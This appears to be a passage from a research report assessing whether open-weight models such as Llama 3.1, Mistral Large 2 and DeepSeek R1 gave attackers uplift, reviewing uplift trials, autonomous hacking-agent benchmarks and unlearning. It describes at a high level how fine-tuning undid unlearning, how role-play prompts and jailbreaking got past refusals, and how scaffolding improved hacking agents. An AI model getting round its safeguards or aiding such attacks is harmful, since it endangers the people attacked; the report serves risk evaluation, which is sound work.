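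Fine-tuning can reverse attempts to remove hazardous knowledge from an open model. Li and colleagues built WMDP partly to measure unlearning, the removal of selected knowledge from a trained model. Their method cut Yi's biology score from 76.3% to 30.9%, close to chance, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%. But when they applied the method to a small Mistral model and then fine-tuned it on text about computer security, its score on the security questions recovered. A developer could therefore publish the weights of a model whose low score was accurate, and a user could then raise that score by fine-tuning. This doesn't settle whether leaving dangerous material out of the original training data would work better.

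### From a model's score to a person's

To find out whether test scores predict uplift, researchers have to give people and models the same questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* did this in 2026 with eight sets of tasks, including the VCT and part of LAB-Bench. Ten people with backgrounds in fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, alternating between using only the internet and using it with several leading models of 2025. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical training and programming experience, did longer tasks, with each person working under only one of these conditions.

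Strong models raised the VCT scores of people who knew little virology from 5.1% with the internet alone to 27.7%, above the experts' score. This is the most encouraging result so far for using test scores as a proxy for uplift.

A model's score was a less reliable guide to what its users would achieve, since they could do worse or better than the model alone. On LAB-Bench, the best model working alone scored 60.5%, while novices using the models scored 42.2%. On a molecular biology test, the figures were 49.2% and 25.3%. People often failed to get the models' best answers, or overrode good ones. On one very hard general exam, however, people with models did better than any model alone.

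In one long virology task, novices with the internet alone scored 58.2% and those with models scored 53.4%, a gap that could easily be chance. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this turned the task from finding the right source into reading it. They had also left out part of the instructions by mistake, so the result needs some caution. If they are right about the paper, much of a model's value to a novice is in finding the right literature, and someone who already has it may gain much less.

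All of these results come from answers on a screen. SecureBio proposes to connect them to laboratory work by looking for "correlates of uplift", test questions that predict whether a model helps people with real experiments. After a laboratory trial, researchers would read the participants' conversations with the model, note where its advice had helped or failed them, and check whether a written test showed the same strengths and weaknesses. If it did, the cheaper written test could replace the expensive trial for later models. Researchers could also give the test to older models such as Llama 2, Mixtral and DeepSeek V3, which are still available to download.

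## Meta's trials of Llama 3.1 with hackers and attack planners

Before releasing Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Meta ran two trials in which people attempted harmful tasks with and without the model. In one, they tried to break into computers on a practice network, and in the other they wrote plans for chemical and biological attacks. Meta found no statistically significant uplift in either trial. Unlike the Llama 2 exercise, both trials compared the model with the internet alone, so they come much closer to measuring uplift. But the hacking trial could only have detected a large effect, and Meta did not publish the figures needed to judge how small an effect the planning trial could have detected.

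### An hour without the model and an hour with it

Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) recruited the hackers for *CYBERSECEVAL 3* from Meta's own staff. Of 141 volunteers, 62 completed the trial. Half were experts who had broken into systems professionally, competed in realistic hacking contests or earned qualifications in the field. The other half counted as novices, but they had technical backgrounds and knew how to use a Linux terminal, so they were much more technically skilled than the general public.

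Each person attacked two machines on Hack The Box, a website where people practise hacking legally. They spent an hour on the first with a search engine, then an hour on the second with the search engine and a chat window with Llama 3.1 405B, in a version that Wan and colleagues call "unmoderated". The model could not act on the target directly, so participants copied text back and forth. An attack had four phases: finding out what services the target was running, identifying a weakness, using it to get in, and taking full control. Participants timed themselves, and a reviewer checked their claims against a record of what they had typed.

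The 31 novices completed a total of 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, a 22% increase. The average rose from about 1.0 to 1.3 phases per person, out of a possible four. No novice took full control of a machine in either hour. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model than without it.

Neither difference was statistically significant. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect, was 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts. Researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05.

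Among people who reached the same phase in both hours, having the model made novices about nine minutes faster per phase and experts just under two minutes faster. This comparison leaves out anyone who got stuck in one hour but not the other.

Novices liked the model more than experts did. Of the 31 novices, 22 felt they had learned faster with it, and 22 said it reduced their mental effort. One participant was pleased to find that the model was as bad at the challenges as they were. But participants' impressions were a poor guide to their results. Those who had sped up were barely more likely than the others to say the model had helped.

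### Why only a large effect could show

Everyone used the model in the second hour, so the results combine its effect with that of everything else that changed between the two hours. Novices had just spent an hour practising on a similar machine, with a break of only five to ten minutes, so they may have done better the second time even without the model. But other things could have slowed people down. Some sessions ran late and cut into meetings, and one participant sat through the model's long replies because the observers might want the full text.

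Wan and colleagues did randomise which machine each person attacked first, so a difference in difficulty between the machines wouldn't distort the result. They could also have controlled for practice and tiredness by randomly choosing half of the participants to use the model in the first hour. Without that, the 22% could come mostly from practice, or tiredness could have made it understate the model's help.

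Chance is the other problem. Novices completed few phases, and some people did much better than others, so the totals could easily have differed by several phases without any help from the model. A rough calculation shows how much. If each completed phase is treated as a separate event, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio 39/32 is

√(1/32 + 1/39) ≈ 0.24,

and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.76 to 1.95. The trial is therefore compatible with a model that made novices complete a quarter fewer phases, and also with one that nearly doubled the number. The calculation is crude because each person contributed several phases, but it gives a p-value of 0.41, fairly close to Meta's 0.34.

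By the same rough calculation, this trial would have had an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result only if the model had nearly doubled the novices' output. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they wanted a larger sample and that only large effects would have shown up, but they still conclude that any benefit to novices was "marginal and inconsistent". That fairly describes the 22% gain, but the data don't rule out a larger one.

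Even a doubling would have been far below OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber attacks, because Hack The Box users mostly rated both machines in the three easiest of its ten difficulty categories. The trial does not rule out that Llama 3.1 gave beginners moderate help with easy targets, and it did not test hard targets.

### Llama 3.1 without a human hacker

Wan and colleagues also let language models attack a Windows server on their own. Software ran each command the model wrote and returned the output so the model could write the next one, 100 times per run. The model's instructions included five leaked usernames and passwords, one of which was genuine.

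Meta completed 85 runs, of which 23 used Llama 405B, 20 used Llama 70B, and the other 42 used GPT-4 Turbo or Qwen 2 72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. All four models could scan the network and find the services running on it. No attempt to exploit a weakness succeeded, and none of the models completed any task that Meta had classed as high-risk. In some runs, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4 Turbo moved data around the network, which normally comes later in an attack.

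The 405B model failed in all 23 runs, but its true success rate could still be as high as 12%. Even a low rate could be useful to an attacker, who can easily repeat an automated attempt. It matters more that Wan and colleagues used one basic prompt, without any planning techniques or fine-tuning. They mention a Google project in which better scaffolding had raised other models' scores on their earlier tests by up to 20 times.

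Llama did better on a set of very small programs with deliberate flaws. The 405B model exploited them better than any other model tested, beating GPT-4 Turbo by more than a fifth. Wan and colleagues call these "toy" programs and did not consider the result a breakthrough, but an open-weight model had beaten a leading closed one at a simplified offensive task.

Their last test of this kind was on spear-phishing, in which a fraudster uses personal details to persuade a particular person to open a harmful file or reveal a secret. A language model played the victims, each with an invented job, home and interests, and the model under test chatted with them. Four people rated ten conversations from each model for persuasiveness on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had produced them. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.90, Llama 3.1 405B 2.62 and Mixtral 8x22B 1.53.

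Meta also had Llama 3 70B play the victim in 250 conversations per model and judge the results. By its scores, Qwen 2 was significantly better than Llama 3.1 405B at achieving the attacker's goals. Anyone could already download Qwen 2, so Wan and colleagues concluded that Llama 3.1 was unlikely to add to the risk. This is a reasonable argument about marginal risk, but it doesn't show how many real people either model could deceive. The judge also scored Llama 3 70B as succeeding in 24% of its attempts, compared with 14% for the much larger 405B model. The smaller model may have been better at deception, but these scores are weak evidence of that because it was judging its own attempts.

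### The chemical and biological planning trial

For the planning trial, Meta gave teams of two six hours to write a plan for a fictional chemical or biological attack. Some teams had no formal training in the relevant fields, while others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. The control teams used only the internet. The rest also had Llama 3.1, in either the 70B or the 405B version, with tools for searching the web and running code. Meta had also loaded hundreds of relevant scientific papers into the system for the model to search.

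These tools made the trial a tougher test than a plain chat window would have. Only the teams with Llama had the collection of papers, so any improvement to a plan from the papers alone would have counted as uplift from the model.

Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored four stages of each plan, from acquiring the agent to delivering it. They considered scientific accuracy, detail, the chance of avoiding detection and the likelihood of success, and discussed their scores to reduce bias before Meta combined them. The teams with Llama did not score significantly higher than those without it, either overall or when Meta looked separately at each version of the model and each type of weapon. Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

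Meta did not publish the number of teams, their scores, the difference between the groups or a confidence interval. It said that it had run a preliminary study and calculated that its sample was large enough, but did not say how large an effect the sample was meant to detect. It also did not say whether the teams had a helpful-only model or one that might refuse.

Without those figures, "no significant uplift" could describe very different results. Suppose that 20 teams plan an attack with the internet alone and 20 others also have a model. Two teams in the first group produce a sound plan, and six in the second. The success rate is three times as high with the model, 30% compared with 10%, but groups this small often differ that much by chance. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.24. The developer can truthfully report no significant uplift, even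 though the 95% confidence interval for the change in success rate runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 44.

If each group instead had 1,000 teams and 100 in each produced a sound plan, the developer would again report no significant uplift, but the interval would extend less than 3 points either side of zero. This larger trial would show that any effect on the success rate is small, whereas the trial with 40 teams shows very little. A researcher would need about 60 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 10% to 30%.

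Meta's experts scored each plan instead of passing or failing it. Scoring usually makes a trial more sensitive, so this one may have needed fewer teams. The separate results for each model and weapon add little reassurance, because each comparison used only some of the teams and so had less statistical power than the main one.

### Two trials of closed models

RAND's early 2024 study also found no significant difference, but RAND published enough detail for readers to work out the margin of error. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, gave teams of three researchers seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to plan a biological attack. The main comparison involved 12 of the 15 teams. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model, labelled A for one team and B for the other.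 RAND did not name the models, which dated from summer 2023, but AI companies had arranged secure access to them.

Eight experts scored the plans from 1 to 9, four on biology and four on operations. Mouton and colleagues multiplied the two scores and took the square root, so that a strong operation could not make up for very poor biology. Scores of 5 and 1 give 2.2, while two scores of 3 give 3.0.

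| Scenario | Internet only | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one (p = 0.64). The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they would have needed ten times as many teams to detect a difference that small.

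The interval is wide, but even a gain of 0.8 points would have left the average plan with several flaws that needed more work. Teams without a model averaged 3.52 points, and a plan needed at least 7 to count as satisfactory. If models of this kind could turn failing plans into workable ones, a trial of this size would probably have shown it.

A team's make-up seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. Two extra teams with little experience of biology or language models came last and third from last among the 15, although both had a model. Another extra team, skilled at jailbreaking, got the highest score, 5.24. Mouton and colleagues credited the team's careful reading of academic papers, not the model. Its score was also slightly inflated, because fewer experts marked the plan and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point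 on average.

The study's main weakness as evidence about open-weight models is that the models it tested refused so often. Model A refused to answer many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. Model B refused less, but its users had to work around its safeguards and check its answers. Mouton and colleagues did not test a model without safeguards, so their result partly reflects refusals that the user of an open-weight model could have removed.

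OpenAI avoided this problem for half the participants in its GPT-4 study. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well as the internet. The biologists had a special version that did not refuse, while the students had the public one. Everyone worked alone on five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher.

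With only 25 people in each arm, OpenAI could have detected only very large effects. It also made many comparisons, which increases the risk of a false positive. If someone tests 20 effects that are all zero, on average one will look significant at the usual threshold. OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, and none of its results were significant. But a stricter threshold also makes real effects easier to miss. OpenAI says in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

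This makes OpenAI's result less reassuring than it first appears. Standard statistical methods are designed to prevent false alarms, but OpenAI, like SecureBio, was more concerned about missing a danger. It thought the version without refusals might help experts find information about biological threats. The larger gain among biologists does not show that experts benefit more than students, because the two groups used different versions of the model and some students lost time trying to get past refusals in theirs.

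The two studies were not entirely independent. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, supplied 18 of RAND's 45 participants and two of its eight judges, and also wrote and marked OpenAI's tasks. Walsh (2024) thought both experiments had such extensive limitations that researchers should use them as a guide to designing better ones rather than regard their findings as conclusive.

### From closed models to weaker open ones

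A finding that GPT-4 gave planners little or no help only sets an upper limit on its effect, and that limit is all that the finding implies about a weaker open model. In RAND's study, the limit was about 0.8 points out of 9, for models that often refused requests.

The argument also holds only if the closed model was tested at its best. A weaker model that answers every question could be more useful than a stronger one that keeps refusing, so OpenAI's results for biologists are a better guide to open models than RAND's. Even that test was limited, because the biologists' version of GPT-4 could not browse the web or run code. They scored less than one point higher on average, and it would be surprising if Llama 2 or the first Mixtral model, used in the same way, had helped them much more.

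Llama 3.1 405B, the best open-weight model in July 2024, was not clearly weaker than GPT-4, so nobody could infer its safety from trials of GPT-4. People who compared the two models' answers for Meta rated them about equally good overall, and Llama did better than GPT-4 Turbo on the toy hacking programs. The direct evidence from people planning attacks with Llama came from Meta's own trial. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) later used dialogues with the same model to argue that it could already guide a motivated user.

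### Meta as the judge of its own release

Meta wanted to release Llama 3.1, and it also designed the trials, analysed the results and decided what to publish. A company in this position can get a convenient answer without falsifying anything. If it will release the model unless it finds significant uplift, it benefits from running a small trial, which is less likely to find any than a large one.

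There is no sign that Meta kept its trials small on purpose. Wan and colleagues blame a shortage of supervisors, volunteers and Hack The Box accounts. They also published the 22% gain among novices, a long list of flaws in their own design and the code for their automated tests, none of which helped the company's case. Meta did more than Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek, for which Ho and Berg found no biological-risk tests. But Meta's openness about the hacking trial doesn't make up for the numbers missing from its account of the planning trial, which concerned the more serious danger.

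A developer can limit its own discretion by deciding in advance what would count as uplift. Gupta and colleagues did this in 2026 when they tested an unreleased model for their employer, Amazon. An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant, equaled at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared in both new plans and revised ones. Each group in each field had 35 to 49 participants.

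This kind of rule stops a company from explaining away an awkward result, but it still favours small trials because it treats a model as safe until the evidence against it is statistically significant. The opposite rule would require the developer to show that the whole confidence interval lies below the agreed limit. A trial that was too small would then fail, so the developer would have a reason to recruit more people.

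If the limit were a tenth of the scale, RAND's study would have been borderline, since its interval ends at about 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 9. Meta's hacking trial would have failed for novices, because it could not rule out a gain of nearly one of the four phases. Nobody outside Meta can apply the rule to the planning trial without its scores.

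## Open models as autonomous hacking agents in 2024

Some attackers would prefer a model that breaks into computers alone to one that advises a human hacker, because one person could run hundreds of copies. Llama 3.1 405B never broke in during Meta's autonomous tests. Several outside groups also tested open-weight models in 2024, using other tools and targets. The open models failed every task in the studies from early that year, but by August the largest new ones could break into some easy practice machines.

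### How a hacking agent is tested

Hacking agents generally work in the same loop as Meta's autonomous runs. The model writes a command, software runs it on a computer loaded with hacking tools, and the model reads the output before writing the next one, until it succeeds or runs out of turns. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) allowed 15 turns and showed the model only its original instructions and the last three exchanges, so it could easily lose track of something it had found earlier.

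The target is a practice machine or program with a known weakness. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the organisers hide a string of characters, called the flag, where only a successful attacker can read it. The flag makes success easy to verify, but an agent that completes most of the attack but doesn't find the flag scores nothing. So some researchers also count the steps an agent completes, or record separately whether it gets into a machine and whether it takes full control.

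### GPT-4 against the open models of early 2024

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues built practice websites with 15 different flaws. They gave AI agents a web browser, a terminal and six public documents about web hacking, but did not tell them which flaw each site had. GPT-4 exploited 11 of the 15 flaws at least once in five attempts. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, exploited one, and the eight open-weight models, including Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, exploited none. The researchers estimated that a human analyst would take about 20 minutes to check a site for a flaw.

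Counting the best of five attempts makes an agent look more reliable than it is. GPT-4 succeeded in 42.7% of individual runs. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* each time, and the runs are independent, its chance of at least one success in five is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵,

which is 94% for *p* = 0.427. GPT-4 managed only 73% because the tasks were not equally hard: it solved some every time and four of them never. The best of five is still a reasonable measure for an attacker who can retry freely, though failed attempts may alert a defender.

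Most of the open models failed because they could not use the tools correctly. OpenChat 3.5, which has only 7 billion parameters, did better and tried the right kind of attack about a quarter of the time, but could not adapt to the website's responses. The GPT models had some advantage because they ran on an OpenAI service designed for tool use, while the open models relied on general-purpose software. But GPT-3.5 had the same advantage and exploited only one flaw, so the service cannot explain most of the gap.

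Two months later, the same group tested the same ten models on flaws in real software. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) used 15 publicly known flaws that some users might not yet have fixed. Given the official description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 at least once in five attempts, and succeeded in 40% of runs. Without the descriptions, it exploited one. GPT-3.5 and the open models exploited none, even with the descriptions. The researchers assumed an expert would need about 30 minutes per flaw.

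In *AutoAttacker*, Xu, Stokes and colleagues (2024) focused on what an intruder does after getting into a network. They set 14 tasks on a small simulated company network and ran each three times, with up to 30 rounds per run. With the models' randomness at its lowest setting, GPT-4 succeeded in 41 of 42 runs and GPT-3.5 in 6. The 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2 completed none of the tasks. The study gives no human times for comparison.

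Llama 2 lacked accurate knowledge of the hacking tools and often wrote commands in a form the software could not use. It could also take in only about half as much text at once as GPT-4. Refusals did not cause its poor results, since a role-playing prompt got all four models to answer all ten test questions about attacks. GPT-4's near-perfect score also calls for some caution, because Xu and colleagues had switched off the antivirus software and made the network insecure in advance.

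### Did GPT-4 look up the answers?

The security researcher Chris Rohlf thought GPT-4 had succeeded with known flaws by finding and using existing code, and had not shown that it could work out an attack from a description. The agent could search the web, and Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, found simple published exploits for 11 of the flaws. The official database entries linked to these exploits. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, it failed because the description left out a detail that the published exploits contain.

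Fang and colleagues did not release their prompts, their code or the agent's output, so outsiders cannot check how often the agent copied. However, one of their results supports Rohlf. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 still identified the correct flaw in a third of cases, but it could exploit only one of the flaws it identified. If it had been able to write exploits unaided, it should have exploited more of them.

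The criticism makes GPT-4's score less alarming, but it also makes the open models look worse, because they failed at tasks even though a web search would probably have turned up most of the answers. An attacker would have been better off searching for the exploit than using one of these models.

Rohlf raised similar doubts about the earlier experiment in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024), pointing out that ordinary automated tools had been able to exploit many such flaws for years and that the researchers had not compared GPT-4 with any of them. The researchers had also tried GPT-4 on about 50 real websites that they chose for looking old and neglected. GPT-4 found a flaw in one site, which held no personal information.

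Later work suggests that published solutions can raise scores considerably. *CTFusion* (2026) tests the same agents on an older public collection of challenges and in live contests. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, solved 19.4% of the older challenges and 9.7% of the live ones. Harder live challenges may explain some of the difference. Closed models have since acquired the skill that Rohlf found no evidence of in 2024. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview had built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox security patches.

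### Larger open models on competition tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested newer models on 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. They recorded how long the first human team took to solve each challenge, with times ranging from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. These times are a demanding comparison, since the first team to finish is faster than most competitors.

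Each model had one attempt at each challenge. In a separate run, the researchers guided it through intermediate questions before asking for the flag.

| Model | Weights | Flags found, of 40 | Longest human time for a solved task | Flags found with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | closed | 7 | 11 minutes | 6 |
| GPT-4o | closed | 5 | 11 minutes | 7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | closed | 4 | 11 minutes | 5 |
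| o1-preview | closed | 4 | 11 minutes | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | open | 3 | 9 minutes | 6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | open | 3 | 9 minutes | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | closed | 3 | 9 minutes | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | open | 2 | 9 minutes | 3 |

The open models no longer scored zero, and two of them matched Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. But every model scored so low that the test could hardly distinguish between them. Even if Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved every task that Llama 3.1 405B did, plus four more, a sign test, which counts only the tasks where the two models differ, would give a p-value of 0.125. The gap was clearer on the intermediate questions, where Claude answered 43.9% correctly and Llama 20.5%.

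Llama 3.1 405B came closer to the leaders on the 15 challenges in *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024), scoring 69% to GPT-4o's 73%. Smaller open models did much worse.

### Downloadable models that broke in

The strongest evidence that open models had caught up comes from a Cambridge master's thesis. Heckel (2024), in *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, set agents against nine easy machines from Hack The Box, the practice site that Meta had also used. Each machine had one flag for an ordinary user's account and another for full control. Heckel ran GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model from July 2024, three times on each machine. WizardLM2, a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, attempted only five of the machines. The totals across all runs were:

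| Model | Weights | Runs | Got into the machine | Found the full-control flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | closed | 27 | 17 | 11 |
| Mistral Large 2 | open | 27 | 15 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | open | 27 | 8 | 3 |
| WizardLM2 8x22B | open | 15 | 6 | 6 |

Heckel concluded that the newest downloadable models were on a par with GPT-4o, a leading closed model. The results support this for Mistral Large 2, which took full control of the same five machines as GPT-4o at least once. Llama did worse than the conclusion suggests, taking full control of only two machines and getting in less than half as often as GPT-4o.

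The range of targets was also narrow. Heckel left out machines that required the agent to use web pages or do slow password cracking, and developed the agent on two of the nine machines. Most of the machines had known flaws that a standard hacking toolkit could exploit, and solutions to all the machines were public. No model found either flag on three machines that needed more interaction. Heckel does not report how long the machines take humans, and warns against treating the results alone as proof of a significant threat.

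In another comparison, Llama 3.1 405B outperformed GPT-4o. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (Isozaki, Shrestha and colleagues, 2024) divided attacks on 13 practice machines into 152 tasks. People carried out the models' suggestions under strict rules, and when a model failed a task, they gave it the answer before moving on. Llama completed 65 tasks and GPT-4o completed 52, but neither completed every task on any machine.

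These agents were not fully autonomous, and the human help may have favoured Llama. Llama tended to give general advice, so the testers had to ask it exactly what to do. They also adjusted its prompts but left GPT-4o's at the defaults. The result shows that the two models were roughly comparable as advisers, but with one trial per task, it is weak evidence that Llama was better.

### Models, tasks or scaffolding?

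The change between early and late 2024 came mainly from better models. Xu and colleagues gave Llama 2 elaborate scaffolding, with separate components for planning, summarising and reusing successful commands, but it completed no tasks. Mixtral 8x22B solved three competition challenges with a much simpler set-up. Newer open models were better at following instructions and using tools, which earlier ones had often failed to do.

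Heckel's tests of smaller models support this explanation. Three models with 8 or 12 billion parameters used the same agent as the large ones and made no meaningful progress on three of the easiest machines. One had extra training on cybersecurity material, but this did not help because the model still could not follow instructions well enough.

Much of the difference in absolute scores comes from the choice of tasks. GPT-4 could complete nearly all of AutoAttacker's tasks, which came with detailed objectives on an insecure network. The newer GPT-4o solved only 5 of Cybench's 40 challenges, but this does not indicate a decline in ability.

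Heckel's autonomous runs differed from Meta's in both tasks and scaffolding. Meta's software ran each command separately, which made interactive hacking tools hard to use. Heckel kept one terminal session open and let the agent wait for slow commands to finish. With this setup, Llama 3.1 405B got into machines in 8 of 27 runs, after failing in all 23 of Meta's. But Heckel also chose easy targets, so it's unclear from the two studies how much of the improvement came from the scaffolding.

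Other experiments changed the scaffolding and kept the tasks the same:

- Isozaki and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 405B a running summary, a structured to-do list and a searchable hacking reference. On two machines, it went from 9 completed tasks out of 21 to 14.
- *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes a planning agent that directs several specialised ones. On 14 real flaws, this arrangement did up to 4.3 times as well as earlier agents.
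- Zhang and colleagues tried a more flexible terminal with the two best closed models, allowing three attempts per challenge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 7 flags to 8, but GPT-4o fell from 7 to 4.

Even the ranking of two agents can change from one study to another. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports scores of 19.0% for D-CIPHER and 13.5% for EnIGMA on the same set of challenges, and attributes the difference to D-CIPHER's design. When *CTFusion* tested both agents with the same three models, EnIGMA scored higher, at 16.3% to 12.6%. A small difference between an open model's score in one paper and a closed model's score in another is therefore very weak evidence that either model is more capable.

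None of these studies showed an open model defeating a well-defended target, which is roughly the ability OpenAI's "High" threshold describes. Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large 2 could sometimes exploit old, known flaws on machines built to be broken into. This ability could still matter because many computers on the internet go unpatched, but conventional hacking tools already exploited the same kinds of flaws.

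### Phishing text and simple scripts

A model can help a criminal without carrying out the whole attack. It can write a fraudulent email, translate it or draft a short program, while the criminal chooses the victim and fixes the mistakes. These tasks are much easier for a model than issuing the long series of correct commands that an autonomous attack requires. In Meta's phishing test, human raters found Llama 3.1 405B only slightly less persuasive than GPT-4 Turbo.

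Heckel describes an illicit market with hundreds of AI services for writing malware and deceiving people. This market shows that criminals wanted such help, but not that open models made them more successful. State-backed hackers were also using GPT-4, a closed model, in their daily work.

Safeguards against requests for harmful code were also often weak. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, report that 13 models specialised for programming refused requests for harmful programs less often than requests for information on the same subjects, by between 4.5 and 71.8 percentage points. These figures do not show whether the programs worked or whether a criminal could have found equally good ones online.

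For this kind of help, the main advantage of an open-weight model may have been that no AI company could see a fraudster's requests.

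## Qwen 2.5, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1

Newer open-weight models soon overtook the ones that had broken into practice machines in August 2024. Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 in September. DeepSeek released V3 in late December and R1 on 20 January 2025. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on all but one of 22 benchmarks. The technical reports for Qwen 2.5 and V3 contain no test of whether the models could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Anthropic and the US government later tested some of DeepSeek's models, mainly R1 and its successors.

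### What the developers published

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) covers general knowledge, mathematics, programming, languages and long documents. It discusses harm only when describing the reward model, a second model that scores answers during training. Alibaba wanted the reward model to give higher scores to answers that were truthful, helpful and harmless, and tested whether it could identify the safer of two answers. It scored 92.7% on that part of a public benchmark. This result doesn't show how Qwen 2.5 itself would respond to a question about a weapon.

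The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) is similar. V3 scored 87.0% on the same safety questions when DeepSeek used it to judge other models' answers. The report's discussion of limitations covers V3's speed and the large amount of hardware it needs, but not misuse.

A revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1's safety training in more detail. DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, trained a reward model to tell them apart, and used it near the end of R1's training. This training did not measure R1's knowledge of weapons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Congress in September 2025 (*Questions for the Record*) that DeepSeek had not disclosed what testing, if any, it did before release, and had no published policy requiring such testing. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but Ho and Berg had also found no biological-risk tests from DeepSeek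 or Alibaba.

### How reasoning training turned V3 into R1

DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base, the version of V3 trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. It first made an experimental model called R1-Zero by training V3-Base on problems in mathematics, programming and logic, without showing it how to reason. The model wrote out its reasoning and then a final answer. Software checked the answer against the correct one, or ran the model's program to see whether it worked.

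For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers, and DeepSeek compared each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the kind of reasoning that led to the correct answers more likely. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the model has no difference to learn from.

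During 10,400 rounds of this, the model began to write much longer answers, check its work and try other approaches. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek made R1 by adding the safety training, ordinary writing tasks and examples of clear reasoning.

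DeepSeek gave these rewards for mathematics, code and logic, but it reports that R1-Zero also did well on graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry questions. Reasoning could plausibly also help an attacker with troubleshooting. On BioLP-bench, o1-preview scored much higher than GPT-4o, which suggests that it could, although the two models may have differed in ways other than reasoning.

The answer for "before 2025" therefore depends partly on R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. On 31 December 2024, the public could download V3 but not R1. However, DeepSeek had already used an internal version of R1 to write training examples for V3. The released V3 had picked up some of R1's behaviour as a result, and it scored 39.2% on the AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o.

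The ingredients for a reasoning model were also public. Anyone could download V3-Base, and both Alibaba and DeepSeek had already described using the same training method, which compares answers in groups. But few people could have afforded to apply it on this scale. At 512 answers per round, R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million answers, many of them thousands of words long, from a model with 671 billion parameters. A lone attacker could not have managed that. A large company or a government might have, but probably not in the three weeks before DeepSeek published the result. Novices could not use R1's abilities until its release on 20 January 2025, so a strict answer about the period before 2025 should leave those abilities out.

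### Willing to answer, but able to help?

Two weeks after R1's release, Schneider (2025) published an interview in *ChinaTalk* with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei said that Anthropic tests whether models can produce information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. He said a DeepSeek model had done worse than basically any other model the company had tested, because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever against generating this information".

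But Amodei told ChinaTalk almost immediately afterwards that he did not think "today's models are literally dangerous in this way", though he thought they might be later that year or the next. The poor result was about the model's willingness to answer rather than its ability to help. A model that answers every question about weapons but gets the important details wrong isn't much help, as the people who used the modified Llama 2 discovered.

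Amodei did not name the model or say when Anthropic had tested it. R1 is the most likely candidate, since Clark's answers to Congress describe an analysis of it by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous capabilities. Clark also covered R1-0528, an updated version from May 2025. Anthropic concluded that neither model had capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks". R1-0528 did about as well as the original on Anthropic's biological tests.

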